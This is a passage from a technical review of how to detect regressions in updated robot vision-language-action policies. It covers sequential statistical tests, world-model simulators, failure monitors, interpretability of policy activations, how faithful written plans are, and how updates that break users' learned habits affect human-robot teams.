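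Suppose an owner has 44 tasks to check and can use paired runs in a simulator. With 128 pairs per task, the check takes 44 × 128 × 2 = 11,264 runs, or about 188 hours at one minute a run. It reliably finds only drops of about 14 points or more. At the 5% level, it produces about two false alarms among the 44 tasks if the update changed nothing. The usual correction, dividing the 5% among the 44 tests, reduces the chance of any false alarm to 5% but raises the smallest drop the check reliably finds to about 20 points.

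The complete loss of a skill takes far fewer trials to detect than a drop in success from 90% to 80%, although that drop doubles the number of failures. If a robot used to succeed at a task 90% of the time, three failures in a row would occur by chance only once in a thousand. Three runs of each of the 44 tasks take a little over two hours and would expose any skill that had disappeared. Ordinary fine-tuning on demonstrations can lower a policy's performance on its earlier tasks by 70 or 80 points, so this check is worthwhile for every owner.

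### Stopping as soon as the answer is clear

If an engineer tries to save trials by running an ordinary significance test after each one and stopping at the first positive result, the risk of a false alarm grows with every test. Snyder and colleagues designed a method called STEP that allows repeated testing. The engineer chooses a maximum number of trials in advance, and STEP spreads the permitted 5% risk of a false alarm over them. For each possible count of successes so far, it calculates whether the evidence is strong enough to stop.

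STEP needs few trials to tell two policies apart when their success rates differ widely. On a real two-armed robot, Snyder and colleagues compared two versions of a towel-folding policy that succeeded in 56% and 92% of 50 trials. STEP distinguished them after 19 to 23 trials per version, depending on the maximum number of trials allowed. With smaller differences, it often reached no decision. In two comparisons on a task with a carrot and a plate, the observed success rates differed by 8 and 9 percentage points, and 100 trials per policy settled neither. Snyder and colleagues estimate that gaps of this size would require a maximum of about 500 trials.

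Giving credit for partly finished tasks helps, because each trial then carries more information. *Beyond Binary Success* introduces a test called N-SCORE that does this. An engineer looking for a decline would start with an evidence score of 1 and multiply it after each pair of trials by

1 + ξ(r_old − r_new)

where r_old and r_new are the two versions' scores on that trial, from 0 to 1, and ξ is a weight chosen from the earlier results. When the evidence reaches 20, the engineer can conclude that the new version is worse, with at most a 5% risk of error. If the old version always finished the task, the new one always finished half of it, and ξ stayed at 0.5, the evidence would grow by a quarter each time and pass 20 after 14 pairs.

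*Beyond Binary Success* reports that N-SCORE needed 598 trials on five simulated tasks, compared with 1,280 for STEP and 2,000 for a fixed design. On five real tasks, N-SCORE needed 286 out of 500 trials. One task in each group remained undecided.

These savings are less useful for checking an update than for comparing two rival policies. A sequential test stops early only when it finds a difference. If the update did not affect 40 of the 44 tasks, the test would usually run to its maximum length on all 40 and end inconclusively. An owner can't treat an inconclusive result as proof that performance on a task hasn't dropped, since a drop too small for the test to detect would give the same result. Better handling of multiple comparisons would help somewhat. *AnyRank* (2026) ranks many policies by reallocating the permitted risk of error among comparisons instead of fixing an equal share for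 each, and the same method could apply to comparisons across many tasks.

### Checking an update before adopting it

ROBO-COP, the system presented in *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), is the closest existing work to regression testing for a robot in use. A language model decides when to call a π0.5 policy and when to use scripted movements. The system collects the successful parts of the robot's attempts and fine-tunes the policy on them. It then tries the new version during ordinary work and keeps the old one ready to take over.

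ROBO-COP adopts the new version only if it performs the skills that the training was meant to improve and the overall success rate has not fallen by more than a set margin. It also checks each skill s that earlier updates added:

r_new(s) ≥ r_old(s) − δ

Here r is the share of calls in which the policy finishes the skill, and δ is the permitted loss. If the new version fails any of these checks, the old one stays in service.

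ROBO-COP's checks rejected 5 of 12 updates. Across ten simulated tasks, its success rate from new starting positions was 73.8%, compared with 64.8% for the frozen policy. A version that retrained every 30 attempts and adopted every update unchecked reached 65.8%. That version also trained at different times, so the checks may not account for the whole difference. But the unchecked version did worse than the frozen policy on three of the four tasks where ROBO-COP rejected its first update.

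Zhang and colleagues also tested ROBO-COP on three tasks with a real robot arm. It accepted an update for one task, and success in 20 test trials then rose from 35% to 70%. It rejected an update for the second task and never trained on the third. When the researchers forced an update on the third task, the robot succeeded in 20% of trials instead of 40%.

ROBO-COP would still miss most of the interference that owners worry about. Its check for lost skills covers only skills that earlier updates added and that the robot used often enough during the trial period, not skills the base policy had from the start. Each task also had its own learning run, so the experiments could not show whether training on cups damages towel folding. On the real arm, the trial period lasted ten attempts. A policy whose success rate had dropped from 90% to 80% would still succeed in at least nine of those attempts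 38% of the time.

Regression tests work better where each test takes almost no time or effort to run. *Self-Regression-Test* (2026) describes tests for agents that revise their own skills. The tests check properties of an answer rather than requiring an exact match. In an audit of 600 updates, half of them harmful, the tests missed 11% of the harmful updates and wrongly reversed 8% of the others. Similar tests could check whether a robot has folded a towel, for example, but each would require a physical or simulated run and someone or something to judge the result.

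The engineer must also keep the test software the same. In *One Verdict Is Not Enough* (2026), which concerns tests for learned models of the world, revising the test code changed which tests passed, even though the model's weights stayed fixed. The paper recommends treating a new failure as a reason to investigate, since it doesn't prove the model has got worse.

### Simulators that learn from video

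A simulator can run thousands of tests overnight, but someone first has to build each kitchen and object. A learned world model avoids much of this work. This network takes a starting image and the policy's motor commands and generates the images the robot's cameras would probably record next. The policy responds to those images with new commands, and this repeats until a person or another model judges whether the task succeeded. An owner could in principle start from a photograph of the actual kitchen.

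World models already rank different policies well. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), a video model ranked eight policy variants in the same order as real trials on 80 combinations of scene and instruction, although it predicted lower success rates than the robots achieved. *RoboWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.989 with a real-world ranking of eight policies, using 100 hours on a high-end graphics processor. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 over 540 evaluations of six policies, using a model trained on failures as well as successes.

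A high correlation is easier to achieve when the policies differ greatly, but an update check compares two versions that may be nearly the same. *PrimeSim* (2026) gives errors in percentage points, which are more informative here. Its world model predicted the success rates of eight policies, which ranged from 29% to 85%, with an average error of 2.8 points and a maximum of 7. These figures combine ten tasks and measure agreement with the LIBERO simulator, so they don't establish how well the model would predict success on a single task with a real robot.

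In the same experiment, a weaker world model predicted a 66.7% success rate for the best policy and 67% for another. Their actual rates were 85% and 79%. If these had been the old and new versions of one policy, the predictions would have hidden the six-point decline from the engineer.

Some world models also generate videos in which the robot completes the task after a failed grasp, as *DreamTrue* (2026) describes. This is the most harmful kind of error in a test meant to find new failures. Additional training reduced the average error in predicted success from 12.9 to 7.1 points on three two-armed tasks. In *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026), some models that used only two steps to generate each prediction, to save computation, ranked the worse of two policies above the better one.

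*GigaWorld-1* (2026) proposes that a world model used for evaluation should preserve the policies' risks as well as their ranking and success rates. For now, world models seem best suited to searching for suspicious tasks, which someone then repeats on the robot.

### Tasks and conditions nobody listed

An engineer can make a test list less arbitrary by deciding systematically what to vary. Gao and colleagues start from a base task, such as putting a carrot on a plate, and define 22 ways to vary it. Some affect only what the cameras record, such as a different table surface. Others change the wording of the instruction or the movement the robot must make, for example when the carrot is heavier or the plate is in the sink. Such tests could catch the kind of loss that Ruiz and colleagues found in altered scenes.

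Testing all these changes is impractical. For 44 tasks, there are up to 968 combinations of task and kind of change, and testing each with 128 pairs would take 172 days of continuous running. Gao and colleagues ran about 1,600 real trials over 14 kinds of change, mostly changing one thing at a time. Tests based on the taxonomy can show that towel folding now fails under a different lamp, but they can't detect a problem with ironing if nobody included ironing in the list of tasks.

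Shared testing networks avoid this problem by letting other people choose the tasks. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes one built at seven universities. An evaluator arranges any scene, writes any instruction and runs two policies one after the other without knowing which is which, then scores each attempt and says which policy did better. About 100 comparisons were enough for a good ranking of seven policies. Evaluators often preferred one policy even when both got the same score, for instance because it moved more swiftly, so this method can detect some changes that success rates miss.

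Nguyen and colleagues did the same on a larger scale in September and October 2026, with 5,699 comparisons at 124 sites. By choosing the most informative pairs of policies to compare, they could get close to the final ranking with 400 to 500 comparisons instead of about 1,000. They also fine-tuned five of the policies on new tasks and found that the earlier ranking did not reliably predict which would then do best. A firm that adapts a highly ranked model therefore still has to test its adapted version.

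A maker could compare the old and new versions of a policy by entering both in such a network. Suppose the new version can no longer do 2% of the tasks that people request. A hundred randomly chosen tasks would include about two of them. But if 30% of outcomes flip by chance, half in each direction, about 15 other tasks would also go from success to failure. Someone would have to repeat all 17 to find the two failures that the update caused. Nguyen and colleagues used each task for only one comparison, which is enough to rank policies but not to confirm that a policy has become worse at a particular task. Current policies also fail at most tasks that evaluators invent, which leaves few successes that an update could turn into failures. In the 2026 tests, no system succeeded more than 13% of the time in any category of task.

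A monitor that watches the robot at work doesn't need a list of tests. Agia describes one called Sentinel, which has two parts. The first compares successive action chunks where they overlap in time. If one chunk moves the robot left and the next moves it right during the overlap, the robot may be about to fail. The second uses a model that processes images and text to check whether the task is still progressing, which catches a robot that moves smoothly without getting closer to finishing. Neither part requires examples of failure or training for the specific task. Agia tested Sentinel in simulation and on a real robot that tucks in a chair. Other monitors try to predict failure from the policy's internal activations.

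Sentinel responds to failures regardless of their cause and does not compare the robot's performance before and after an update. To find out whether an update is responsible, the owner would have to record alarms for each task and policy version. A laundry that folds 200 towels before an update and 200 afterwards gets about as many trials as the 90% and 80% example requires, without any extra testing. However, customers are exposed to the failures in the meantime, and a job that comes up twice a year will never produce enough data.

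Of these remedies, only shared networks and monitors can reveal a change in a task that neither the maker nor the owner thought to test, although world models could too if someone generated instructions at random. These monitors would still miss a robot that follows a consistent plan and finishes folding a towel but now passes its elbow a few centimetres from someone's face.

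## Whether the policy's inner workings can be read

Tests and monitors cover only situations the robot has met, in reality or in a simulator. An engineer who could read the network itself might learn how the robot would behave in others. A useful reading would explain why the robot acted as it did, predict what it will do in a new scene, and identify what an update changed. Researchers have made some progress on explanation and less on prediction, and they have barely begun to study what updates change.

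### Why one activation means little

In a classical pipeline, an engineer can look up where the perception stage placed the tap. A VLA may hold the same information somewhere among the thousands of activations in each layer, but looking for a single activation that rises when, for example, the gripper nears a bowl usually fails. As Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) explain in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, a policy represents far more quantities than a layer has activations. It therefore spreads each quantity over several activations, each of which mixes parts of many quantities.

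Suppose a layer has only two activations and represents three quantities, each as a direction:

| Quantity | Direction |
|---|---|
| Gripper near the bowl | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Gripper about to close | (0.8, −0.6) |
| Arm moving down | (−1, 0) |

When the gripper is near the bowl and about to close, the layer adds the first two directions and produces (1.4, 0.2). The first number alone isn't enough to identify this situation, because a strong signal for closing could also make it 1.4 when the gripper is nowhere near the bowl.

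A probe is a simple formula that researchers train to recover one labelled quantity from the activations. If the two activations are 1.4 and 0.2, a probe for "near the bowl" could multiply them by 0.6 and 0.8 and add the results, which gives 0.84 + 0.16 = 1. Probes can recover only quantities that someone has labelled, and they may recover information that the policy never uses.

A sparse autoencoder looks for directions without labels. Its encoder turns the activations x into a longer list of numbers f, most of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds the activations from that list:

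f = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = c + Σ fᵢuᵢ

Here ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, each uᵢ is a learned direction, called a feature, and W, b and c are also learned. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction, and the second keeps the number of active features small. If the rows of W are the three directions in the example and b is zero, the encoder turns (1.4, 0.2) into (1, 1, 0), so the first two features are on and the third is off. The decoder then adds the first two directions and recovers (1.4, 0.2). The method is less exact when overlapping directions are active together. If the gripper is near the bowl while the arm moves down, the activations are (−0.4, 0.8), and the encoder gives both features 0.4 instead of 1.

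Researchers have to change the activations and watch the robot to find out whether the policy uses the information that a probe or a feature picks up. In activation injection, they record the policy's activations during task A, then write them over the corresponding activations at each step of task B. If the robot then moves as it did in task A, the injected activations must carry information that determines the movement.

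### Task A's activations during task B

Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) used all of these methods in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, a study of five VLAs and, as a control, a small policy that takes no instructions. The study covers more than 420,000 runs. They wanted to explain why a fine-tuned policy that reliably puts a can of soup in a basket drops the can off the table when someone moves the basket five centimetres. The policy might misjudge where the basket is, or it might repeat a movement towards where the basket stood during training.

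In π0.5, they overwrote the activations for the 50 planned actions in two layers of the action expert. They then checked whether the robot's movements were closer to those of task A or task B:

| Policy | Episodes | Closer to task A | Success at task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 3,150 | 99.8% | 0.0% |
| π0.5 | 1,968 | 99.6% | 2.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 1,079 | 96.4% | 5.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 270 | 57.0% | 0.0% |
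| SmolVLA | 720 | 52.1% | 0.0% |

The middle column leaves out steps that were about equally close to both tasks, which made up only 0.3% of steps for π0.5 but 60% for X-VLA. SmolVLA's average combines two different effects. Injection into its action expert pulled the arm towards task A's path 78.6% of the time, while injection into its backbone did so only 25.6% of the time and tended to make the arm stall.

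When Grant and colleagues injected random activations of the same size into π0.5, the policy never completed the task in 50 episodes, and its movements were no closer to A than to B. A disturbance alone is therefore enough to make the policy fail, but not to make it follow A's path.

Grant and colleagues conclude that these policies learn movements tied to fixed positions in the workspace. The injection result is weaker evidence for this than the 99.6% suggests. They overwrote the last two of the action expert's 18 layers, just before the network produces its motor commands. The activations there may already encode a finished movement, in which case injecting them would replay A's commands regardless of what is on the table.

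Their tests on a real UR10e arm fit this interpretation. When they injected activations recorded during a block-stacking run, a fine-tuned π0.5 stacked blocks in 26 of 26 trials, although the instruction was to put a plush toy in a bowl. The reverse injection made it put the toy in the bowl in 18 of 26 trials when told to stack blocks. Without injection, the policy never did the other task. They then moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres from its recorded position. With injection, the hand closed at the old position in all 50 trials, gripping the wrong block if one was there and nothing otherwise. Without injection, the policy went to the object's new position.

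So the policy did use the scene to find the object, and its last layers held the resulting movement. An engineer who reads those layers could learn where the arm is about to go, but would have to look at earlier layers to learn why. Benchmarks that Grant and colleagues cite give better evidence of memorised positions. In them, small shifts of the objects cut π0's success rate to 0% on every LIBERO task and π0.5's to 38% at most.

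### Correcting a robot in words

A probe on the late layers classified the type of instruction a model had received, such as a correct one, an empty one or one beginning with "don't", with over 99% accuracy. Yet four of the five models gave the instruction less weight than the scene whenever the scene alone identified the task. Without an instruction, π0.5 succeeded in 55.0% of trials on LIBERO-Spatial and 31.6% on LIBERO-Object, compared with 91.0% on both when it had one. On LIBERO-Goal, where all ten tasks share one scene, removing the instruction cut success from 92.6% to 5.8%. When instructed not to do a task, π0.5 did it in 29 of 30 trials.

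The same architecture can behave quite differently depending on its training. Without an instruction, SmolVLA failed all 500 trials on LIBERO-Object, but a version trained for another simulator lost only three points on easy tasks.

*VLA-Trace* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, 2026) traced how the instruction takes effect by cutting connections between the instruction, the images and the robot's actions. On LIBERO-Goal, π0.5 normally succeeded in 96.0% of trials. Its success rate was 96.5% when its actions could not draw on the instruction directly, but 4.0% when they could not draw on the images. Cutting the exchange between words and images inside the backbone lowered success to 11.5%. The instruction evidently works by changing how π0.5 represents the scene. OpenVLA, by contrast, failed every trial when its actions had no direct access to the text.

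Some words also matter more than others. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) took 10,000 recorded moments from LIBERO-10 and changed the instruction in five ways: substituting synonyms, using more general words, reversing directions, naming objects absent from the scene, and removing the text. The actions predicted by π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 changed greatly with reversed directions or missing text, but hardly at all with rewording or absent objects. The experiment compared predicted actions with the original recording and did not run the robot, so it shows that "left" and "right" affect the predicted movement but not that the robot would go the correct way.

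These results suggest that if a robot picks up a cup after the user says "don't pick up the cup", the words probably reached the network, and repeating them more clearly may not help. Words work best for choosing between tasks that the robot was trained to do in the same scene under different instructions. A correction such as "more gently" may have no effect if the training instructions never varied in how gently to act. RoboThink's untrained policy likewise reacted to the presence of advice but not to its meaning.

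### Reconstructions that leave out what matters

Grant and colleagues also trained more than 520 sparse autoencoders and found features for 79 concepts, covering motion, objects and space. To check that an autoencoder had captured the information needed to control the robot, they replaced the policy's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction while the robot was running. One version for π0.5 first averaged the activations over the 50 planned actions. It reproduced over 95% of the variation in its input, but the success rate fell from 89.9% to 3.3%. Averaging had removed the differences between approaching an object, handling it and finishing.

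A high score for reconstruction can mislead because it counts every direction equally. Suppose 99% of the variation in a layer lies along a direction that doesn't affect the arm, and 1% lies along a direction that decides when the gripper closes. A reconstruction that drops the second direction still scores 99%, but the gripper no longer gets its signal. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) therefore also measures the error by its effect on the policy's output:

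average of (e · g)²

where e is the reconstruction error and g is the gradient of the log-probability of the policy's actions with respect to the activations. An error in a direction with no influence on the actions then counts for nothing.

The damage from averaging depended on the model. Averaging made no real difference to SmolVLA, and in OpenVLA-OFT the damage disappeared when Grant and colleagues wrote the reconstruction back in a different way. They also found that removing a single feature had no effect for 28% to 92% of concept-task combinations, depending on the model, probably because several features represent the same concept. An engineer who finds a feature for "grasping" therefore can't assume that the policy depends on it.

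### Steering by speed, height and object

Steering can test an interpretation. If a feature stands for speed, turning it up should make the robot faster. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) did this first, in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, without a sparse autoencoder. They found the words most closely associated with each neuron by comparing the fixed contribution it adds to its layer's output with the model's vocabulary. They then grouped neurons whose words related to "fast", "slow" or "up", and held a group's activations at a fixed value during a run.

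In simulation, they steered OpenVLA on ten long LIBERO tasks, with ten runs per task for each setting. The hand moved 27.7% farther on average when they changed the "fast" group of neurons than when they changed the "slow" group. The effect ranged from almost nothing to large, depending on how many neurons they changed and how strongly. Changing "up" neurons only in the early layers barely moved the hand, while changing them only in the late layers worked nearly as well as changing them in every layer.

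They also steered a version of π0 on a real UR5 arm. They fine-tuned it on 75 recordings of moving a toy penguin at various heights and 120 of moving a toy seal at various speeds, with instructions that didn't mention height or speed. They report that steering could then make the arm move low, high, slow or fast. This control is useful, but the fine-tuning recordings already included all four kinds of movement.

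Choosing an object or a position takes finer control than making the arm faster. An ordinary sparse autoencoder describes each feature with one number, so it needs several features to cover a position that varies smoothly in space. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers* describes each feature with three numbers, learned from about 52 million activations. In a test on a real robot, the instruction named one of two objects to put in a basket, and the researchers edited a few features of the object's name to redirect the robot to the other object. This worked in 93.3% of 60 trials, compared with 75.0% with ordinary features. For edits to what the policy represents in the image, however, ordinary features carried over better to new scenes, reproducing 97.3% of the intended shift, compared with 84.6% for the three-number features.

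Even a correctly named feature can have the opposite effect when an engineer uses it to control the arm. Ahmed and colleagues held features for directions of movement at high values, and in OpenVLA the arm moved as the name predicted for 12 of 14 concepts. In π0.5, a feature named for movement along one axis reliably indicated the direction the arm would take, but turning it up reduced the share of steps in that direction from 36% to 6%.

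### Explaining and predicting failures

When a gripper closes just short of a bowl, an observer can't tell whether the policy misjudged the bowl's position or closed too early. Ahmed and colleagues built a system called MIND to distinguish such cases. If the feature for "about to close" is on while the feature for "gripper near the bowl" is off, MIND reports an early decision to close.

MIND fits a sparse autoencoder to recorded attempts at tasks and gives a feature a name from a fixed list only if the named fact holds almost every time the feature is on. It then tests the names on other attempts, where they must hold at least 90% of the time. For OpenVLA, these included attempts at a task that MIND had never processed. Testing on new attempts matters because a feature that responds only to one remembered episode can't help predict behaviour in new scenes. An earlier study classed at most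 one feature in ten as general, but Ahmed and colleagues attribute this low share partly to the study's averaging of activations. *Beyond Task Success* also distinguishes memorised features from those that reflect the present situation and those that anticipate what comes next.

To detect failures, MIND calculates a score s from how long and how often each named feature has recently been on. The score is a weighted sum, so it splits exactly into parts:

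s − s̄ = Σ wⱼ(zⱼ − z̄ⱼ)

Here zⱼ is one measure of a feature's recent activity, wⱼ is the weight on that measure, and the bars mark averages over successful attempts. The largest terms show which features contributed most to the alarm, and a language model describes those features in a short note.

With π0.5 in simulation, MIND caught 99% of failures, with false alarms on 3% of successful attempts. A monitor that used all the activations without naming them caught 95%, with 6% false alarms. MIND's explanations were much less reliable than its alarms. They identified the right type of failure in 15 of 48 cases for OpenVLA and in 3 of 8 on a real robot's stove task. On the real robot, the main monitor was not clearly better than chance. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to operators stopping failed attempts after about two seconds, which left little of each failure to learn from.

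MIND's alarm usually comes after things have started to go wrong. Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026) asked in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* whether a warning can come while the robot could still recover. They ran OpenVLA 500 times on LIBERO-10, where it succeeded 51.6% of the time. From saved moments in failed runs, they let the policy try again repeatedly, and they set the point of no return where it stopped succeeding more than 10% of the time. A predictor that used sparse features then raised an alarm when the estimated probability of failure passed a threshold:

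| Threshold | False alarms in successful runs | Failures flagged in time | Median warning, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64% | 88% | 190 |
| 0.7 | 25% | 55% | 160 |
| 0.9 | 14% | 33% | 70 |

An operator would have to accept false alarms in a quarter of good runs to catch about half of the failures in time. Some individual features predicted failure better. Of the 30 runs in which one of them was strongest, 29 failed, typically with the robot hovering almost motionless beside its target. Such a feature indicates when a run went wrong but doesn't establish why. *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) uses similar features to decide what to change in the network.

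### Policies that state a plan

Some policies write a plan in ordinary language before they act, so anyone can read it without a probe. The plan explains the robot's behaviour only if it determines the action. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish functional reasoning, which improves performance, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the policy chose its action. On 200 scenes, they compared a driving model before and after reinforcement learning. Its predicted path often improved even where its written reasoning stayed the same or got worse.

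A plan that matches the action doesn't prove faithfulness either, because the network could compute the action without using the text and still generate a plausible plan. *Do What You Say* (2025) addresses the more obvious problem of actions whose outcome doesn't match the plan.

Researchers can test whether a policy's actions bypass its written plan by changing only the plan. In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) tested DeepThinkVLA, a policy that writes a new plan before each chunk of ten actions. On LIBERO-Goal, they put the wrong object in the instruction, so that "turn on the stove" could become "turn on the cream cheese box". Then they replaced the resulting plan with the one the policy writes when the instruction is correct. Success rose by 47.8 points, and all ten tasks improved, so the plan does influence the robot. But success remained 38.0 points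 below normal, a larger gap than the 5 to 15 points they had predicted, so the wrong instruction probably still affected the actions directly.

Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) got a less encouraging result with the same policy. In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, they trained a separate model to detect when the written reasoning was going wrong and steer it towards better wording. The share of correct statements about whether the robot was holding something rose from 69.3% to 90.2%, but task success hardly changed across 1,509 simulated episodes. In one case the policy wrote that it had grasped a box of cream cheese when it hadn't, and correcting the sentence barely changed the planned movement. The method did help a driving model called Alpamayo 1.5, whose collision rate fell by 30.4% on difficult scenes.

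The two results for DeepThinkVLA are compatible. Trinh and colleagues changed which object the plan named, in scenes where only language could determine the goal. Karnik and colleagues mostly corrected statements about things the cameras also recorded, such as the state of the grip, and the policy may have relied on the images instead. If so, an owner can put some trust in the part of a plan that names the target but little in its account of what the robot is doing. Written reasoning can influence a decision only if the model produces it before the action, and *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) reports that its influence is strong in that case.

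π0.7's subtask line comes before the action, so it could have this influence. But the line reaches the model as part of the prompt, and the experiments with instructions show that a VLA can register such text without following it.

### After an update

If an engineer names a policy's features, checks them by steering, and then fine-tunes the policy on tasks with cups, the names and effects found earlier may no longer hold. No published study appears to have tested this, but several results suggest that the engineer shouldn't rely on the earlier findings.

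Häon and colleagues made the most direct comparison, examining a version of π0 before and after fine-tuning on DROID. Almost all of the largest changes were in how neurons favour particular motor commands, while the ordinary words they favour changed only modestly. A neuron associated with "slow" might therefore keep that association but affect the arm differently. Shi and colleagues found that fine-tuning reorganised π0.5's representations of text most, but mainly changed OpenVLA's representations of images, so which representations survive may depend on the model.

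Training can also change how much a probe finds. In *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (2026), a probe for details relevant to the action explained 81% of the variation when the image encoder was trained with the rest of the policy, but only 24% when the encoder was frozen.

Fitting a new sparse autoencoder after each update could change nearly a fifth of the named features even if the update changed nothing in the policy. When Ahmed and colleagues fitted two autoencoders to the same OpenVLA weights from different random starts, the two shared only 81% to 83% of their named features. Keeping the old autoencoder avoids this variation but can give false readings. In the example with two activations, suppose an update swaps the directions for "near the bowl" and "about to close", and the later layers adjust so that the robot moves exactly as before. The old autoencoder's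 "near the bowl" feature would then activate whenever the gripper is about to close.

Features may be more useful for choosing data before training than for working with a policy afterwards. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers* identifies a feature in π0.5 that is active when the robot recovers from a missed grasp. The researchers fine-tuned a policy on the DROID recordings without letting it learn from the 1.4% of actions where this feature was strong. When someone closed the gripper by hand before a grasp, this policy took 12.9 seconds on average to reopen it, compared with 3.1 seconds for a policy trained on all the actions. The policy trained without those actions still completed all 20 ordinary pick-and-place trials. An engineer could use this method to identify which recordings teach a behaviour before removing or adding them, though the experiment covered only one behaviour and did not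 test other tasks.

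## What users and safety rules ask of a robot whose behaviour changes

People who live or work with a robot can't inspect its network, so they learn what it does by watching it. After a few weeks, they know how close they can stand and which jobs they can leave it to finish alone. An update can make that knowledge wrong even if it raises the robot's average success rate. Sheidlower and colleagues argue that a robot has to be predictable as well as good at its tasks, citing earlier research on human-robot interaction. Their argument depends on how much people rely on a robot's habits and what happens when those habits change.

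### How people learn a robot's habits

Aronson and Short (2024), in *Intentional User Adaptation to Shared Control Assistance*, studied people who steer a machine while a program guesses their target and helps them reach it. The machine's motion is a blend:

a = γu + (1 − γ)s

Here u is the person's command, s is the program's, and γ is the person's share of control. Twenty-four people, most of them students, used arrow keys to steer a fast-moving ball into bubbles on a screen. Each played one minute with no assistance (γ = 1), one with equal shares (γ = 0.5) and one with the program in full control (γ = 0), where the keys affected only its guess about which bubble the player wanted. Players popped more bubbles with more assistance, and they also described playing differently:

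| Strategy described, of 24 players | No assistance | Equal shares | Program in control |
|---|---|---|---|
| A specific technique of their own | 16 | 7 | 6 |
| Aiming at clusters of bubbles | 7 | 11 | 0 |
| Following the robot | 2 | 7 | 18 |
| Pressing keys at random | 1 | 0 | 10 |

The recorded key presses matched these descriptions, since players changed direction less as the assistance increased. Within a minute, they had worked out roughly what the program would do for them.

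Aronson and Short then set up a real robot arm in a public walkway, where 30 people tried to pick up one of two cups of candy. This time the program pulled the arm toward three points where there was no cup. In their first four attempts, all at the same difficulty, participants succeeded 42 times out of 120. The 16 who had succeeded at most once then used a slower arm with a weaker pull and succeeded in 61 of 64 attempts. Participants also improved with practice, succeeding on average 0.3 more times each in the later halves of the two sets than in the earlier halves.

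Some participants found places above a cup where the arm would stay almost still, and they started the descent from there. These places were an unplanned result of the balance between the person's push and the program's pull, so they would move if the program changed. Suppose γ is 0.5 and a user has learned to hold the arm still by pushing right as hard as the program pulls left. If an update reverses the pull, the same push sends the arm to the right at full speed.

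The experiment included a milder version of such a change, because the researchers reversed the pattern of false targets between the two sets of attempts. The nine people who stayed at the same difficulty throughout succeeded in 18 of 36 attempts before the change and 16 of 36 after it, so they didn't improve with more practice. They may have lost a habit that had been helping them. But they had also done better than average in the first set, perhaps by luck, and the study wasn't designed to test for a lost habit. The tasks were also simple and the sessions short.

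People may also take more risks once they trust a machine to protect them. In *Highly Parallelized Data-driven MPC for Minimal Intervention Shared Control* (2019), participants controlled a race car and a balancing robot while a program intervened to keep the machines safe. Many deliberately operated at the edge of what was safe to test the program, but were much more cautious without it. This was an informal observation, not a measured result. *Learning to Share Autonomy Across Repeated Interaction* (2021) describes a similar expectation, that people will stop using the joystick once they are confident that the robot recognises their task. Someone who has seen an arm stop short of people a hundred times may start reaching past it, so a change of a few centimetres in where it stops would matter most to experienced users.

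### When a more accurate system makes a team worse

In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) tested what happens when a system starts making errors on different cases. Workers recruited online played a game in which an AI called Marvin judged whether objects were defective. A worker who accepted Marvin's answer earned 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong. The worker could instead ask for the correct answer, which earned nothing.

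Marvin was right 80% of the time at first, so accepting every answer also earned nothing on average. To make money, workers had to learn which objects Marvin got wrong, such as blue squares. After 75 of the 150 objects, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85%. For some workers, the errors stayed in the same category, and for others they occurred in only part of it, such as small blue squares. For a third group, Marvin began making errors on objects it had previously judged correctly.

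An update that makes Marvin more accurate can still reduce a worker's earnings. Over 100 objects, a worker who knows exactly where the old Marvin fails earns 80 × 4 cents, or $3.20. If the update only removes errors, a worker with the same habits still earns $3.20. In the worst case, all 15 of the updated Marvin's errors fall on objects where the worker has learned to trust it. Then 65 right answers earn $2.60 and 15 wrong ones cost $2.40, which leaves the worker with 20 cents.

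The experiment's results were consistent with this. Until they learned the new pattern, workers whose Marvin made new kinds of error did worse than workers whose Marvin never improved. Workers did better after an update that introduced no new errors.

Bansal and colleagues call an update compatible if the new version gets everything right that the old one did. Their compatibility score is

C = (cases both versions get right)/(cases the old version gets right)

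They also trained classifiers to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and loan defaults, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. Every classifier became more accurate, but C was only between 0.40 and 0.76. At 0.40, the retrained classifier got wrong 60% of the cases that the first one had got right.

The same score, C, can be calculated for robots from the counts of kept and broken successes in paired comparisons. For the π0.5 policy with 65 edited word entries, C was 0.99 on the paraphrased instructions. For the base policy with an editor trained on four RoboTwin tasks, it was 0.30 on the 12 other tasks. But chance lowers the score even when nothing has changed, and C was only 0.57 for the two runs of the same weights on the butter and raisins task. A maker would therefore do better to compare success rates for each task, as ROBO-COP does for the skills it checks.

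To make updates more compatible, Bansal and colleagues add a penalty to the training loss:

L_c = L + λD

D is the loss on examples that the old version got right, so an error on one of these counts 1 + λ times as much as an error elsewhere. With a small λ, the new classifier became more compatible and lost little accuracy, but further gains in compatibility reduced accuracy more. A robot maker could do something similar by giving extra weight to recordings of tasks the old policy did well, which is a form of replay.

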